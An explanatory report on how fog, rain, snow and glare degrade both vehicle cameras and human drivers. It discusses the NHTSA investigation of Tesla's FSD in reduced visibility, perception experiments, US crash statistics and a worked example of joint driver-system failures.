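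Thin, even layers of condensation or dried salt are harder to detect. They lower the contrast of the whole image and have no outline, so they can look like haze outside. On an unlit road at night, a dirty patch does not stand out because most of the image is already dark and unchanging.

The position of a mark matters more than its size. The 4 mm drop described earlier, which can hide a distant car, covers only about 1% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image. A system that warns only when dirt covers, say, 20% of the image would give no warning.

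These methods say nothing about the air. Behind a spotless windscreen, a dirt detector correctly reports clean glass in fog with 50 m visibility.

### Comparing the camera with a radar or a map

A second sensor can reveal misses that the camera's image alone cannot. Suppose a radar tracks 40 moving vehicles between 60 and 100 m away over several minutes, and the camera finds ten of them. The camera's recall at that distance is then about 25%, give or take 13 percentage points. This comparison measures the miss rate almost directly, whether the cause is fog, spray, glare or dirt.

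Comparing camera and radar detections only works in traffic, however. On an empty road there is nothing to compare, and the first vehicle the car meets may be a stopped one. Pedestrians reflect radar weakly, so agreement on cars is little evidence that the camera can still detect people on foot. The radar can also be at fault, because slush may block it or it may report a metal cover in the road as an obstacle, so a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

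A detailed map allows a similar test with fixed objects. If the camera usually recognises a particular sign from 150 m and today recognises it only from 50 m, its range has probably shrunk. Unlike a test using lane markings near the car, this one covers the long distances that matter at motorway speeds. It fails if the map is out of date, a lorry blocks the view or snow covers the sign. It also can't check the camera's range between mapped objects.

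### Measuring uncertainty

Engineers can train several networks separately, run them on the same frame and measure how far their results differ. Two of five networks may draw a box around a faint pedestrian while three do not, and that disagreement is a useful warning. In dense fog, all five may find nothing, and because they agree, the measured uncertainty is low despite the danger.

Another measure compares the whole image, rather than individual objects, with the training images. It picks up fog if the carmaker trained the detector on clear days, but it can also set off the alarm for a sunny valley under fresh snow, which is unfamiliar even though the camera sees it perfectly well. Adding foggy images to the training set is a sensible way to improve the detector, but it makes fog familiar and so weakens the alarm. The alarm may then fail to go off even in fog as dense as in the 50 m scenes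 in *FogDrive*, where training on fog did not make up the loss.

A system that recognises bad conditions still fails to catch many of its misses. In Salvi and colleagues' study, the upper estimate for hazardous misses stayed high even after they excluded such conditions.

Each method also needs a threshold for warning the driver, which is hard to choose because poor visibility is rare. Suppose 1% of driving takes place in conditions that impair the camera, and a detector recognises 90% of those conditions but also raises an alarm in 2% of normal driving. Only about 31% of its alarms would then be correct. A stricter threshold prevents most of the false alarms, but the driver is then warned later, or not at all, when fog arrives.

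### Tesla's system and the first four crashes

The fullest public record of how cars on sale detect degraded camera visibility comes from a US defect investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a partial automation system that relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed a degradation detection system and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update.

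NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers an estimated 2,410,002 cars and describes four crashes that happened after a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone. Tesla had reported all four under a standing order that requires carmakers to report crashes involving such systems.

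The agency's earlier investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, dealt largely with whether drivers paid attention. *Fog, dust, and sun glare are causing Tesla crashes* (Krisher, 2024) quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a non-profit group, who thought the agency had changed its approach and was now asking whether the system could detect hazards at all, however attentive the driver was.

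The fatal crash happened in November 2023 on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona. Lincoln Daily News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* gives the police account. After two vehicles crashed and blocked one lane, two people got out of a Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic past the wreck. A Tesla Model Y then hit the 4Runner and one of the people directing traffic, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. The police did not charge the Tesla's driver, because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. According to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*, sun glare had also caused the earlier collision.

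The police say the crash happened shortly after 5 p.m. on 27 November, while NHTSA dates it to 28 November. Time zones may explain the difference, since 5 p.m. in Arizona is midnight in universal time.

The cause of the poor visibility is less clear in the other crashes, because NHTSA lists sun glare, fog and airborne dust for the first four together without saying which applied to each. The case is therefore better evidence about poor visibility in general than about fog. Federal crash records could give more detail, but the government redacts parts of them. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) raise the same problem about more recent deaths.

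### Late alerts and lost vehicles

On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. The new opening notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars. The investigation now also includes the 2025 and 2026 model years, so the increase of almost 800,000 cars does not mean that the fault had appeared in more of them.

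By then the agency had counted nine crashes, still with one death and one other reported injury. NHTSA wrote that in the crashes it had reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system had not recognised the problem or had warned too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

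The agency does not say in how many crashes FSD lost track of a vehicle and in how many it never detected one, although the difference matters for the remedy. If FSD had been tracking a vehicle that then vanished from the middle of the lane, software could have used the disappearance as a sign of trouble. Where FSD never detected the vehicle, only a separate check on visibility could have produced a warning.

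The alleged fault had also narrowed, from a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility (2024) to a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately (2026). Under the 2026 description, missing a car in fog is not in itself the alleged defect.

According to the notice that closed the first stage, also titled NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after the event, and began developing an update to degradation detection the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Even in those three, an earlier alert would have helped only if the driver could still act on it. In March 2026 NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

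The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

The crash count does not give a crash rate either. A fair rate would need the distance driven in fog, glare and dust. According to MarketBeat, a Tesla representative said the customer fleet had driven nearly 10 billion miles on FSD, but most of those miles were presumably in good visibility, so dividing the nine crashes by that total would make the rate look too low. The agency has since asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which will not show how far the cars drove in poor visibility.

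### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests on 2 July 2026 in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as particles in the air or light sources that stop the system from classifying objects or the path ahead. A footnote adds that wipers may clear general rain and headlights may clear darkness, so the investigation largely excludes ordinary rain.

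That line is reasonable for water on the glass but less so for spray in the air. Dense spray and falling snow seem to fit the definition, although the letter's only examples are glare, fog and airborne dust.

Several of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern how the system recognises poor visibility. Tesla has used at least two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, NHTSA wants the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare and dust, the classification thresholds, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. The questions suggest that both are image classifiers trained on labelled scenes. Such classifiers can work well in conditions common in their training data but miss rarer ones, so the number of foggy examples could indicate how well they recognise fog.

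The agency also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how long after the alert it disengages. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 28 m each second, so if the system took two seconds to recognise fog and one more to issue the alert, the car would travel 83 m before the driver knew of the problem. Other requests cover the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and which conditions it cannot recognise at all.

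An alert must also catch the driver's attention. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency wants to know why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A carmaker might tone down an alert because it is often false, but drivers can more easily overlook a silent yellow message when the system really is degraded.

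Tesla had also submitted an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the tests and messages behind it. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

The letter also asks whether each of 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, matches what the system can do. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post saying that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch for degradation that the system fails to report.

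### Tesla's account

Krisher reports that Tesla has repeatedly said the system cannot drive itself and drivers must be ready to intervene at all times. This correctly describes the driver's role in partial automation, but it does not address the charge that the system gave drivers no timely sign that they needed to intervene.

According to NHTSA, Tesla described what it calls direct photon counting in an April 2025 earnings call as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw light readings instead of a finished image. Raw readings can preserve small differences in brightness that an 8-bit image loses, which could help with glare. But they cannot recover detail from a pixel that the sun has driven to its maximum, or remove the random variation that extra light brings.

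The benefit is likely to be smaller in fog. When Chen and colleagues tested a 16-bit camera in a fog chamber, noise limited it rather than the number of brightness steps. Tesla's claim was about glare, so even if it is true, it doesn't resolve the problem of fog and dust.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks for test results, a list of the cars that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have helped in each crash. NHTSA also asks whether Tesla adjusted the failsafe thresholds because of photon counting. If Tesla made them less sensitive, warnings would come later, which is safe only if photon counting does help the cameras see better.

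Tesla has also said it changed its cameras, but reports differ on what it said. According to TTNews, executives said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the issues. MarketBeat quotes Musk as saying that Tesla "did change the cameras some months ago" and noting that the filings refer to older vehicles. The second version could mean that only newly built cars have the new cameras.

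The victim's daughter sued Tesla and the driver over the fatal crash. TTNews reports that the case ended in a settlement on undisclosed terms, so the lawsuit will not resolve the technical questions.

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for more time, and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for eight of the 24 requests to 23 September. These eight include the requests about photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the driver alerts and the data from each crash.

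After a separate crash on 13 October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the engineering analysis as under way. No reply from Tesla or decision by NHTSA appears to have become public since the July letter. The agency has raised concerns about the system but has not found it defective, and an engineering analysis can end without a recall.

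## What do fog, rain and snow do to the driver's own perception?

A driver who gets no warning from the car has to spot the hazard through the same weather. The driver must also judge how far away it is and how soon the car will reach it, and keep enough distance from the vehicle ahead. Some of the errors that weather causes in these judgements make drivers more careful, while others make a crash more likely.

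### Noticing that something is there

People need roughly 5% contrast, the level that defines the visibility range, to make out a large dark object by day. In fog with 100 m visibility, the pedestrian in a dark coat described earlier has only that much contrast at 50 m, so a driver may notice the pedestrian only at half the visibility range. On a wet road, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop within 100 m when driving at 90 km/h, but has to be driving at 58 km/h or less to stop within 50 m.

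At night, contrast can be low even without fog. In *Contrast Sensitivity and Night Driving in Older People*, participants drove along a simulated rural road at 60 km/h and named each hazard as soon as they recognised it. An oncoming car appeared at the same moment as the hazard. A man dressed in black had a contrast of 29% with the background, compared with 81% for a man in grey and 87% for a wild boar. The experiment studied eyesight rather than weather, but fog or spray would lower all three values.

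Drivers also have to notice when the vehicle ahead brakes. Rear fog lamps make a vehicle easier to see, but they can be much brighter than its brake lamps. Helliar-Symons and Irving (1981), in *Masking of brake lights by high-intensity rear lights in fog*, warned that the fog lamps may hide the brake lamps if the two are too close together. They varied this separation in artificial fog and had people react to brake lamps at the edge of their view while doing another task.

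### Judging distance

Faraway hills look pale even on a clear day, and people take paleness as a sign of distance. Fog makes nearby objects pale too, so they seem farther away than they are.

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *The foggy effect of egocentric distance in a nonverbal paradigm*, measured how fog changes perceived distance in virtual reality, with 20 people in each of three experiments. Participants looked at a red ball on a foggy lawn, then turned round and moved a basketball in clear air until both seemed equally far away. The three fog densities corresponded to visibility ranges of 150, 75 and 50 m. When the red ball was 45 m away, participants placed the basketball 26% farther away in the thickest fog condition than in the condition without fog. The increase was 10% in the middle density and less than 1% in the thinnest. In another group, tested with the red ball at 50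 m, the distance was 16% greater in the thickest fog, 7% greater in the middle density and 6% smaller in the thinnest, so the effect is clear only in thick fog.

Older studies asked people to state the distance and found larger errors. According to Dong and colleagues, people in an experiment that Ross published in 1967 estimated the distance to a disc 18.3 m away as 10.9 m in clear weather and 21.9 m in fog. Their estimates doubled in fog but exceeded the true distance by only 3.6 m, because they had underestimated it in clear weather. Dong and colleagues believe that matching measures perception more accurately than spoken estimates. They also concede that their fog and equipment differed from those in earlier work, so the method may not explain the whole difference in results.

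The error is larger at night, when a driver may see only the rear lamps of the vehicle ahead. Cavallo, Colomb and Doré (2001) simulated this in a fog chamber with a visibility range of 5 to 15 m. People estimated the distance of lamps placed 8 to 28 m away, and their estimates averaged 60% higher than in normal visibility. The error was greatest when the vehicle had one fog lamp instead of two, or when the lamps were close together. This makes sense because the angle between two lamps shrinks with distance, so closely spaced lamps look like those of a vehicle farther away, and a single lamp provides no such angle. A follow-up by Cavallo, Doré and colleagues, *Distance over-estimation of vehicle rear lights in fog*, tested nine arrangements, with the fog lamps 75 to 135 cm apart and 50 to 90 cm above the ground.

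Few drivers drive in fog with 5 to 15 m visibility, so the 60% error is an extreme value. But even the smaller error of 26% matters, because a driver who overestimates the distance by that much and wants to stay 50 m behind another car will be only 40 m behind it.

### Judging one's own speed

For years, a common explanation for crashes in fog was that drivers don't realise how fast they are going. In *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998) reported that people in a simple driving simulator thought they were moving more slowly as the scene became foggier, and drove faster. Snowden and his colleagues imitated fog by lowering contrast equally for near and far objects, which real fog does not do.

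In *Foggy perception slows us down*, Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues (2012) compared the two kinds of contrast loss in a simulator whose screen filled almost the whole field of view. They matched the two so that the scene's overall contrast fell by the same amount. The simulated fog was very dense, with visibility ranges of 30 and 10 m.

Twelve drivers watched pairs of moving road scenes, one of them always clear, and judged which moved faster. From their answers, the researchers calculated the speed at which each foggy or veiled scene seemed as fast as the clear one. Ten other drivers practised holding 40, 60 and 90 km/h in clear air and then tried to reproduce those speeds without a speedometer. The table gives averages over the three speeds:

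| Visibility | Speed that seemed equal to the clear scene | Speed that drivers chose |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 65 km/h | 85 km/h |
| Fog, 30 m visibility | 55 km/h | 77 km/h |
| Fog, 10 m visibility | 42 km/h | 71 km/h |
| Even contrast loss, moderate | 96 km/h | 94 km/h |
| Even contrast loss, severe | 95 km/h | 101 km/h |

In realistic fog, people overestimated their speed and slowed down. When contrast was reduced uniformly, they underestimated it and sped up, as in the 1998 experiment. Both results are sound, but only Pretto's fog condition resembles fog. Culham (2012) points out in *New ideas on how drivers perceive speed emerge from the fog* that a uniform loss of contrast is closer to what a driver sees through a fogged-up windscreen. Sudkamp, Korec and Souto (2023), in *The effect of contrast on perceived speed in a road-crossing scenario*, also treat the direction of the error as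 depending on the kind of contrast loss.

The likely reason is that different parts of the road move through the driver's view at very different rates. At 100 km/h, with the eyes 1.2 m above the road, a patch of asphalt 5 m ahead moves at about 72 degrees per second, but one 50 m ahead moves at less than 1 degree per second. Fog hides the slow-moving centre of the view and leaves the fast-moving road near the car visible. A uniform loss of contrast weakens both, and people generally see low-contrast motion as slower.

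To check this, Pretto and colleagues created an artificial "anti-fog" that hid near objects more than distant ones. Ten more drivers, asked to hold 60 km/h, drove at 68 km/h in clear air, 53 in fog and 104 in anti-fog. This is strong evidence that the distribution of contrast matters, not just the total. Culham notes that the experiments can't distinguish whether contrast matters by distance, by height or by closeness to the centre of the view, because the farthest part of the road is also the highest and most central.

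The illusion doesn't slow drivers nearly enough for them to stop within the distance they can see. On a wet road, a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs about 78 m to stop from 77 km/h, but visibility in that condition was 30 m. The driver would have to slow to 41 km/h to stop within 30 m, and to 18 km/h to stop within 10 m. These drivers were reproducing a set speed on an empty road, so the experiment measures a bias in perception, not the speed they would have considered safe.

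Drivers on real roads also slow down, though not by much. The US Federal Highway Administration's summary *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* reports that average motorway speed drops by 10 to 12% in low visibility. A driver who slows from 100 to 88 km/h needs about 96 m to stop on a wet road, almost exactly the distance needed from 100 km/h on a dry one. The lower speed therefore makes up for the lost grip but not for the shorter view.

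### Judging time to contact

A driver can judge the time to a collision without knowing the distance or speed. An object of width w at distance d covers an angle of about w/d. If the car approaches it at speed v, that angle grows at a rate of wv/d². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives d/v, the time to collision. For example, a stationary car 1.8 m wide and 100 m ahead covers about 1 degree, and at 100 km/h that angle grows by 0.29 degrees per second. The time to collision is therefore 3.6 seconds.

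Hecht, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating time-to-contact when vision is impaired*, tested how well people judge when an approaching object will hit them if they see it poorly. An object on a screen approached 24 observers at 4 or 5 m/s and vanished after one second. They pressed a button when they thought it would have reached them. On average, they pressed 0.08 seconds too late when the image was clear and sharp, and 0.11 seconds too late when an even grey veil covered the scene. Lenses that blurred their sight made them press earlier, perhaps because they noticed the blur and became cautious.

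In a second experiment, 21 students watched a black ball approach with and without simulated snowfall. They pressed 0.06 seconds too late without snow and 0.05 seconds too early with it. Whether the flakes blew towards the viewer or away made no significant difference, so their motion probably didn't make the ball seem faster. Hecht and colleagues suggest that people may simply find snow distracting or dangerous. Unlike real snow, the simulated flakes never covered the ball.

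These errors are small compared with the time drivers lose in fog. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 3 m in a tenth of a second. A driver who first sees a stationary car at 50 m instead of 100 m has 1.8 seconds before reaching it instead of 3.6, and spends most of those 1.8 seconds reacting. The experiments used speeds below 20 km/h and waits of no more than 1.5 seconds, so they can't show how well people judge a distant obstacle at motorway speed.

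### Why drivers follow closely in fog

In fog, many drivers follow the vehicle ahead more closely when they should leave more space. *Why do drivers maintain short headways in fog?* (Saffarian, Happee and de Winter, 2012) cites motorway measurements that White and Jeffery published in 1980. When visibility fell to 150 m, about 30% of vehicles were within two seconds of the one ahead, about 2.5 times the share in normal traffic in clear weather. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* summarises a simulator experiment by Broughton and colleagues, in which the average gap was 19% shorter in light fog and 33% shorter in dense fog.

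Misjudged distance can explain only part of this. Saffarian and colleagues consider it a marginal cause because they accept earlier findings that people overestimate distance only in fog so dense that they can no longer see the outline of the car ahead. The more recent virtual-reality results suggest that people also modestly overestimate the distance to visible objects, but mostly when visibility is well below 150 m.

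Saffarian and colleagues tested whether drivers stay close in fog because the car ahead helps them steer and makes them feel safer. In a simulator, 27 people followed a car driving at 80 km/h. In fog, they could see it up to about 35 m away. When they controlled the pedals themselves, they stayed on average 26 m (1.2 seconds) behind it in fog, compared with 59 m (2.7 seconds) in clear air.

In other sessions, a computer controlled the gap and moved the car through seven set distances, from 6 to 161 m, while the participants only steered. This allowed the researchers to see how a given gap affected drivers who had not chosen it. At several points, the participants rated their feeling of risk from 0 to 100%:

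| Gap | Felt risk, clear | Felt risk, fog |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 69% | 72% |
| 26 m | 20% | 28% |
| 81 m | 8% | 38% |
| 161 m | 5% | 38% |

In clear air, a larger gap felt safer. In fog, people felt safest when the car ahead was just close enough to see. The increase from 28% to 38% is only borderline statistically significant, but the steering measurements are consistent with it. In fog, the participants moved the wheel about twice as much with a gap of 161 m as with one of 21 m, presumably because they could no longer see the car ahead to steer by it.

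It is harder to say whether close following is also sensible. Saffarian and colleagues argue that it is not irrational, and that drivers should be advised to slow down but not to increase the gap. Caro, Cavallo and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Fog on Motion Discrimination Thresholds in Car Following*, found that following closely also lets drivers see sooner that the gap is changing. But by their account, the faster response only partly offsets the shorter gap, so the driver is worse off overall in an emergency.

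The distances support that concern. If both cars brake equally hard, the driver behind needs a gap as long as the distance covered while reacting. At 80 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 33 m, so 26 m is already too short. If the car ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, the driver behind needs about 83 m on a wet road. In a line of cars 26 m apart, every driver depends on nobody ahead stopping suddenly, which helps explain how fog can lead to pile-ups of dozens of vehicles.

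The simulated road also favoured close following. The car ahead always kept to the middle of its lane, whereas a real one may drift or leave the road. The researchers had told everyone to follow it. One man ignored this and drove at about 40 km/h so that he could stop for an obstacle, and he ended up 4.5 km behind. The researchers left his session out of the analysis, although his speed was about right according to the stopping-distance formula.

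### Rain on the glass and glare from the road

A single drop on the windscreen obstructs a driver's view less than a camera's. If the driver's eyes are 70 cm from the glass, the 4 mm drop described earlier covers only about a third of the width of a car 100 m away. Each eye also looks through a different patch of glass, so one drop rarely blocks both views.

Heavy rain removes much of that advantage, because drops cover the whole windscreen between wiper strokes and the blade crosses the driver's line of sight about once or twice a second. Worn blades also leave a film that makes distant cars and tail lamps harder to see.

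Condensation and dried salt on the glass can make drivers speed up. In Pretto's experiments, people who looked through a similarly even veil drove 10 to 19% faster than in clear air. Some drivers may slow down instead if they notice the loss of contrast, as people did in a test in real cars cited by Hecht and colleagues. But a film of salt that builds up over an hour may be harder to notice than a sudden fog bank. When the glass and the air are both hazy, the two biases in speed perception oppose each other, and Pretto and colleagues did not test which is stronger.

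On a wet road at night, water reflects much of the car's own headlight beam forwards, so the road ahead looks darker and the lane markings fade. Light from oncoming cars, both direct and reflected off the road, scatters inside the eye and on the wet windscreen, adding a veil of light much like the airlight in fog. If a pedestrian is half as bright as the road behind them and glare adds a veil twice as bright as that road, the pedestrian's contrast falls from 50% to 17%.

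Moving snowflakes lit by the headlights can draw the driver's attention away from the road. Hecht and colleagues considered this a possible reason why snow has stayed dangerous. They cite an analysis of Canadian data from 1984 to 2002, in which the additional risk in rain fell from 90% to 50% above normal while the additional risk of casualties in snowfall remained at 87%. Slippery roads are a simpler explanation than distraction, which their own experiment did little to support because people reacted earlier in simulated snow.

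### How dangerous is each kind of weather?

In the United States, about 12% of crashes happen in bad weather. The table gives FHWA's annual averages for 2019 to 2023 and the deaths per 1,000 crashes calculated from them. "Low visibility" includes fog, smoke, dust and blowing snow.

| Weather | Crashes per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 574,000 | 2,810 | 5 |
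| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | about 132,000 | 407 | 3 |
| Low visibility | 33,000 | 488 | 15 |
| All crashes, in any weather | 6,035,000 | about 42,000 | 7 |

The snow figure is the weather-related total minus the other categories. FHWA prints 219,942, which is inconsistent with its statement that snow crashes make up 18% of crashes in bad weather.

Rain accounts for by far the most crashes and deaths, mainly because it is common. Low visibility accounts for less than 1% of crashes, but those crashes are about twice as deadly as the average. These figures don't measure the risk per kilometre driven in each kind of weather. A 12% share of crashes would mean no additional risk if 12% of all driving took place in bad weather, but about double the risk if only 6% did.

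In the Finnish method described in *Accident risk of road and weather conditions on different road types*, researchers compared the conditions at the time of each accident with those that a vehicle picked at random from traffic would meet. For example, if snow fell on 4% of vehicles in traffic and 12% of those in accidents, snow would be overrepresented in accidents by a factor of three.

Stevens, Schreck and colleagues used weather radar to find out whether rain or snow was falling at the place and time of 125,012 fatal crashes in the United States (*Precipitation and Fatal Motor Vehicle Crashes*, 2019). They estimated that precipitation raised the risk of a fatal crash by about 34%. According to Inside Science, the increase was 26% in light precipitation and 146% in heavy precipitation.

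Snowstorms can raise the crash rate much more. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites work by Khattak and colleagues on American interstate motorways. They counted 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres during snowstorms, about 14 times the 0.41 in clear conditions. This high rate is consistent with the low number of deaths per crash in snow, since drivers who slide into each other at low speed often survive.

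Such comparisons are better made by distance driven, because people drive less in bad weather. FHWA reports that heavy snow reduces motorway traffic by 30 to 44%. If 40% fewer cars are on the road and crashes per hour stay the same, the risk per kilometre rises by two thirds.

### Poor visibility or slippery roads?

Crash records rarely show whether the driver saw the hazard too late or saw it in time but couldn't stop. But an older edition of the federal figures, FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Impact Roads?*, does separate crashes on wet roads (about 908,000 a year) from crashes in rain (about 574,000). At least 334,000 crashes a year therefore happened on wet roads when no rain was falling. Lost grip probably played a large part in them, although spray and reflections can also impair the driver's view after the rain stops.

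Counting crashes on slippery roads makes a large difference to the total. FHWA used to attribute 22% of crashes to weather and now attributes 12%, but the newer figure leaves out crashes on roads that were still wet or icy after the bad weather had passed. The drop is therefore not evidence that driving in bad weather has become safer.

Statistical models can partly separate the effect of poor visibility from that of reduced grip. *Crash Frequency Analysis Using Hurdle Models with Random Effects* treats road surface and visibility as separate factors in crashes on Interstate 70, a mountain motorway. Wet and icy surfaces were associated with more crashes. Road sections were also more likely to have a crash-free day when the day's lowest visibility was better, so visibility seems to matter apart from grip. However, the model used only one visibility value per day, so it could not show whether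 a particular crash happened during the hour of worst visibility.

The higher number of deaths per crash in low visibility also suggests that seeing a hazard late matters, because a driver who brakes late hits it faster. Part of the difference may have another cause, such as fog being more common on fast rural roads than in towns.

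## Why is it worse when camera and driver are impaired together?

A backup, whether automatic emergency braking (AEB) or a supervising driver, protects only if it works when the first safeguard fails. Fog, heavy rain and snow make both the driver and the system miss more hazards. Joint failures, in which both miss the same hazard until it is too late, should therefore be concentrated in bad weather, and an estimate of their frequency based on yearly average miss rates will be too low.

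The driver and the partial automation system may have failed together in the fatal Tesla crash in Arizona. According to the police, the sun was in the driver's eyes, and the system did not prevent the collision. NHTSA has said that drivers in such crashes may not have known the system was degraded.

Researchers have measured the two halves of the argument separately. Fotios, Cheal and Fox (2018), in *The effect of fog on detection of driving hazards after dark*, used a scale model of a road at night. People noticed obstacles and lane-changing vehicles at the edge of their view more often, and faster, in thin fog than in thick fog. In the simulated streets of *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a detector's performance on pedestrians generally fell as the fog thickened, and children were a consistent weak point. Neither experiment tested people and a detector on the same hazards, so the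 later steps of the argument depend more on inference:

| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Bad weather makes detectors miss more objects | Measured in real and artificial weather |
| Bad weather makes drivers miss more hazards, or notice them later | Measured, mostly in simulators and models |
| Joint failures concentrate in bad weather | Follows by arithmetic from the first two steps |
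| Driver and detector tend to miss the same hazards | Inferred from physics and from tests with degraded photographs |
| Drivers who rely on the system miss more in bad weather | Mostly inferred, with some simulator evidence |

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that fog makes up 5% of driving and that hazards are equally common in all weather. In clear weather the driver misses 2% of hazards and the system 5%. In fog the driver misses 20% and the system 40%. Assume for now that, within each kind of weather, a miss by one says nothing about whether the other will miss too. The table follows 10,000 hazards:

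| | Clear | Fog | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Share the driver misses | 2% | 20% | 2.9% |
| Share the system misses | 5% | 40% | 6.75% |
| Hazards the driver misses | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| Hazards both miss | 9.5 | 40 | 49.5 |

The camera and driver both fail in about 0.5% of hazards, and about 80% of these joint failures happen in the 5% of driving that takes place in fog. Multiplying their yearly average failure rates, 2.9% and 6.75%, would give an estimate of only about 0.2%.

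The difference between the two results has a simple formula. If p is the share of driving in fog, D the driver's miss rate and S the system's, the yearly averages leave out

p(1 − p) · (D in fog − D in clear weather) · (S in fog − S in clear weather).

Here that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.18 × 0.35, or 0.3%. The additional risk comes entirely from fog impairing both the camera and the driver. If fog impaired only the camera, the first bracket would be zero and the yearly averages would give the right answer, however badly the camera performed.

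The result gets worse if the system tends to miss the same hazards as the driver. Suppose it still misses 40% of all hazards in fog, but 60% of those the driver misses. The number of hazards that both miss in fog then rises from 40 to 60, and the yearly figure increases to about 0.7%.

Part of such an overlap would arise because fog varies in density. Suppose half of the foggy driving is in thin fog, where the driver misses 10% of hazards and the system 20%, and half is in thick fog, where they miss 30% and 60%. The averages are still 20% and 40%. But both miss 2% of hazards in thin fog and 18% in thick fog, which averages 10% instead of the 8% obtained by multiplying the overall averages. A test that treats all fog as one condition therefore underestimates joint failures for the same reason that a yearly average does.

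### When an impaired backup still helps

The same example can also support keeping the system on. Without it, a driver in fog misses 100 of the 500 hazards. With it, only 40 of those are missed by both the driver and the system, so the share of hazards missed falls from 20% to 8%. Even if the system missed 60 of the 100, it would still catch the other 40.

Per hazard, the system helps drivers more in fog than in clear weather. It saves them from 120 of every 1,000 hazards in fog but only 19 of every 1,000 in clear weather, because an attentive driver rarely needs help on a clear day. If drivers switched the system off in fog and their own driving did not improve, joint failures would rise from about 50 to about 110 a year.

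This benefit can disappear if drivers pay less attention because they expect the system to act. Suppose a driver without the system misses hazards at rate D, relying on the system multiplies that rate by k, and the system misses a share m of the hazards the driver misses. The driver and system then both miss hazards at rate k·D·m. The system does net harm only if this rate is higher than D, which happens when k is greater than 1/m.

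| Condition | Driver's miss rate alone | System's share of those misses (m) | Driver's miss rate above which the system does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 5% | 40% (20 times as high) |
| Fog, independent misses | 20% | 40% | 50% (2.5 times) |
| Fog, overlapping misses | 20% | 60% | 33% (1.7 times) |

Fog leaves much less room for inattention. Suppose relying on the system doubles the driver's misses in all weather. On a clear day, the driver then misses 4% of hazards, and the driver and system both miss 0.2%, a tenth of the 2% the driver would miss without the system. In fog, if their misses overlap, the driver misses 40% and both miss 24%, which is worse than the 20% the driver would miss without the system. Reliance that does almost no harm on clear days can therefore be harmful in fog, and the driver would have had little chance to find this out beforehand.

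The PARTS crash estimates are evidence that AEB does no net harm in ordinary bad weather. They come from cars in everyday use, so they already include the effects of any reliance on AEB, and they still show a benefit in bad weather, though a smaller one. Partial automation encourages far more reliance because the car steers and controls its speed for long stretches. Drivers who switch it off in fog but leave AEB on return to active driving and still have a backup.

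### Taking over in fog and snow

A system that drives without supervision asks the driver to take over when the system reaches its limits. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* points out that bad weather affects the driver and can also weaken the system's sensing, which may trigger a takeover. Takeover requests are therefore likely to come when drivers are less able to respond well.

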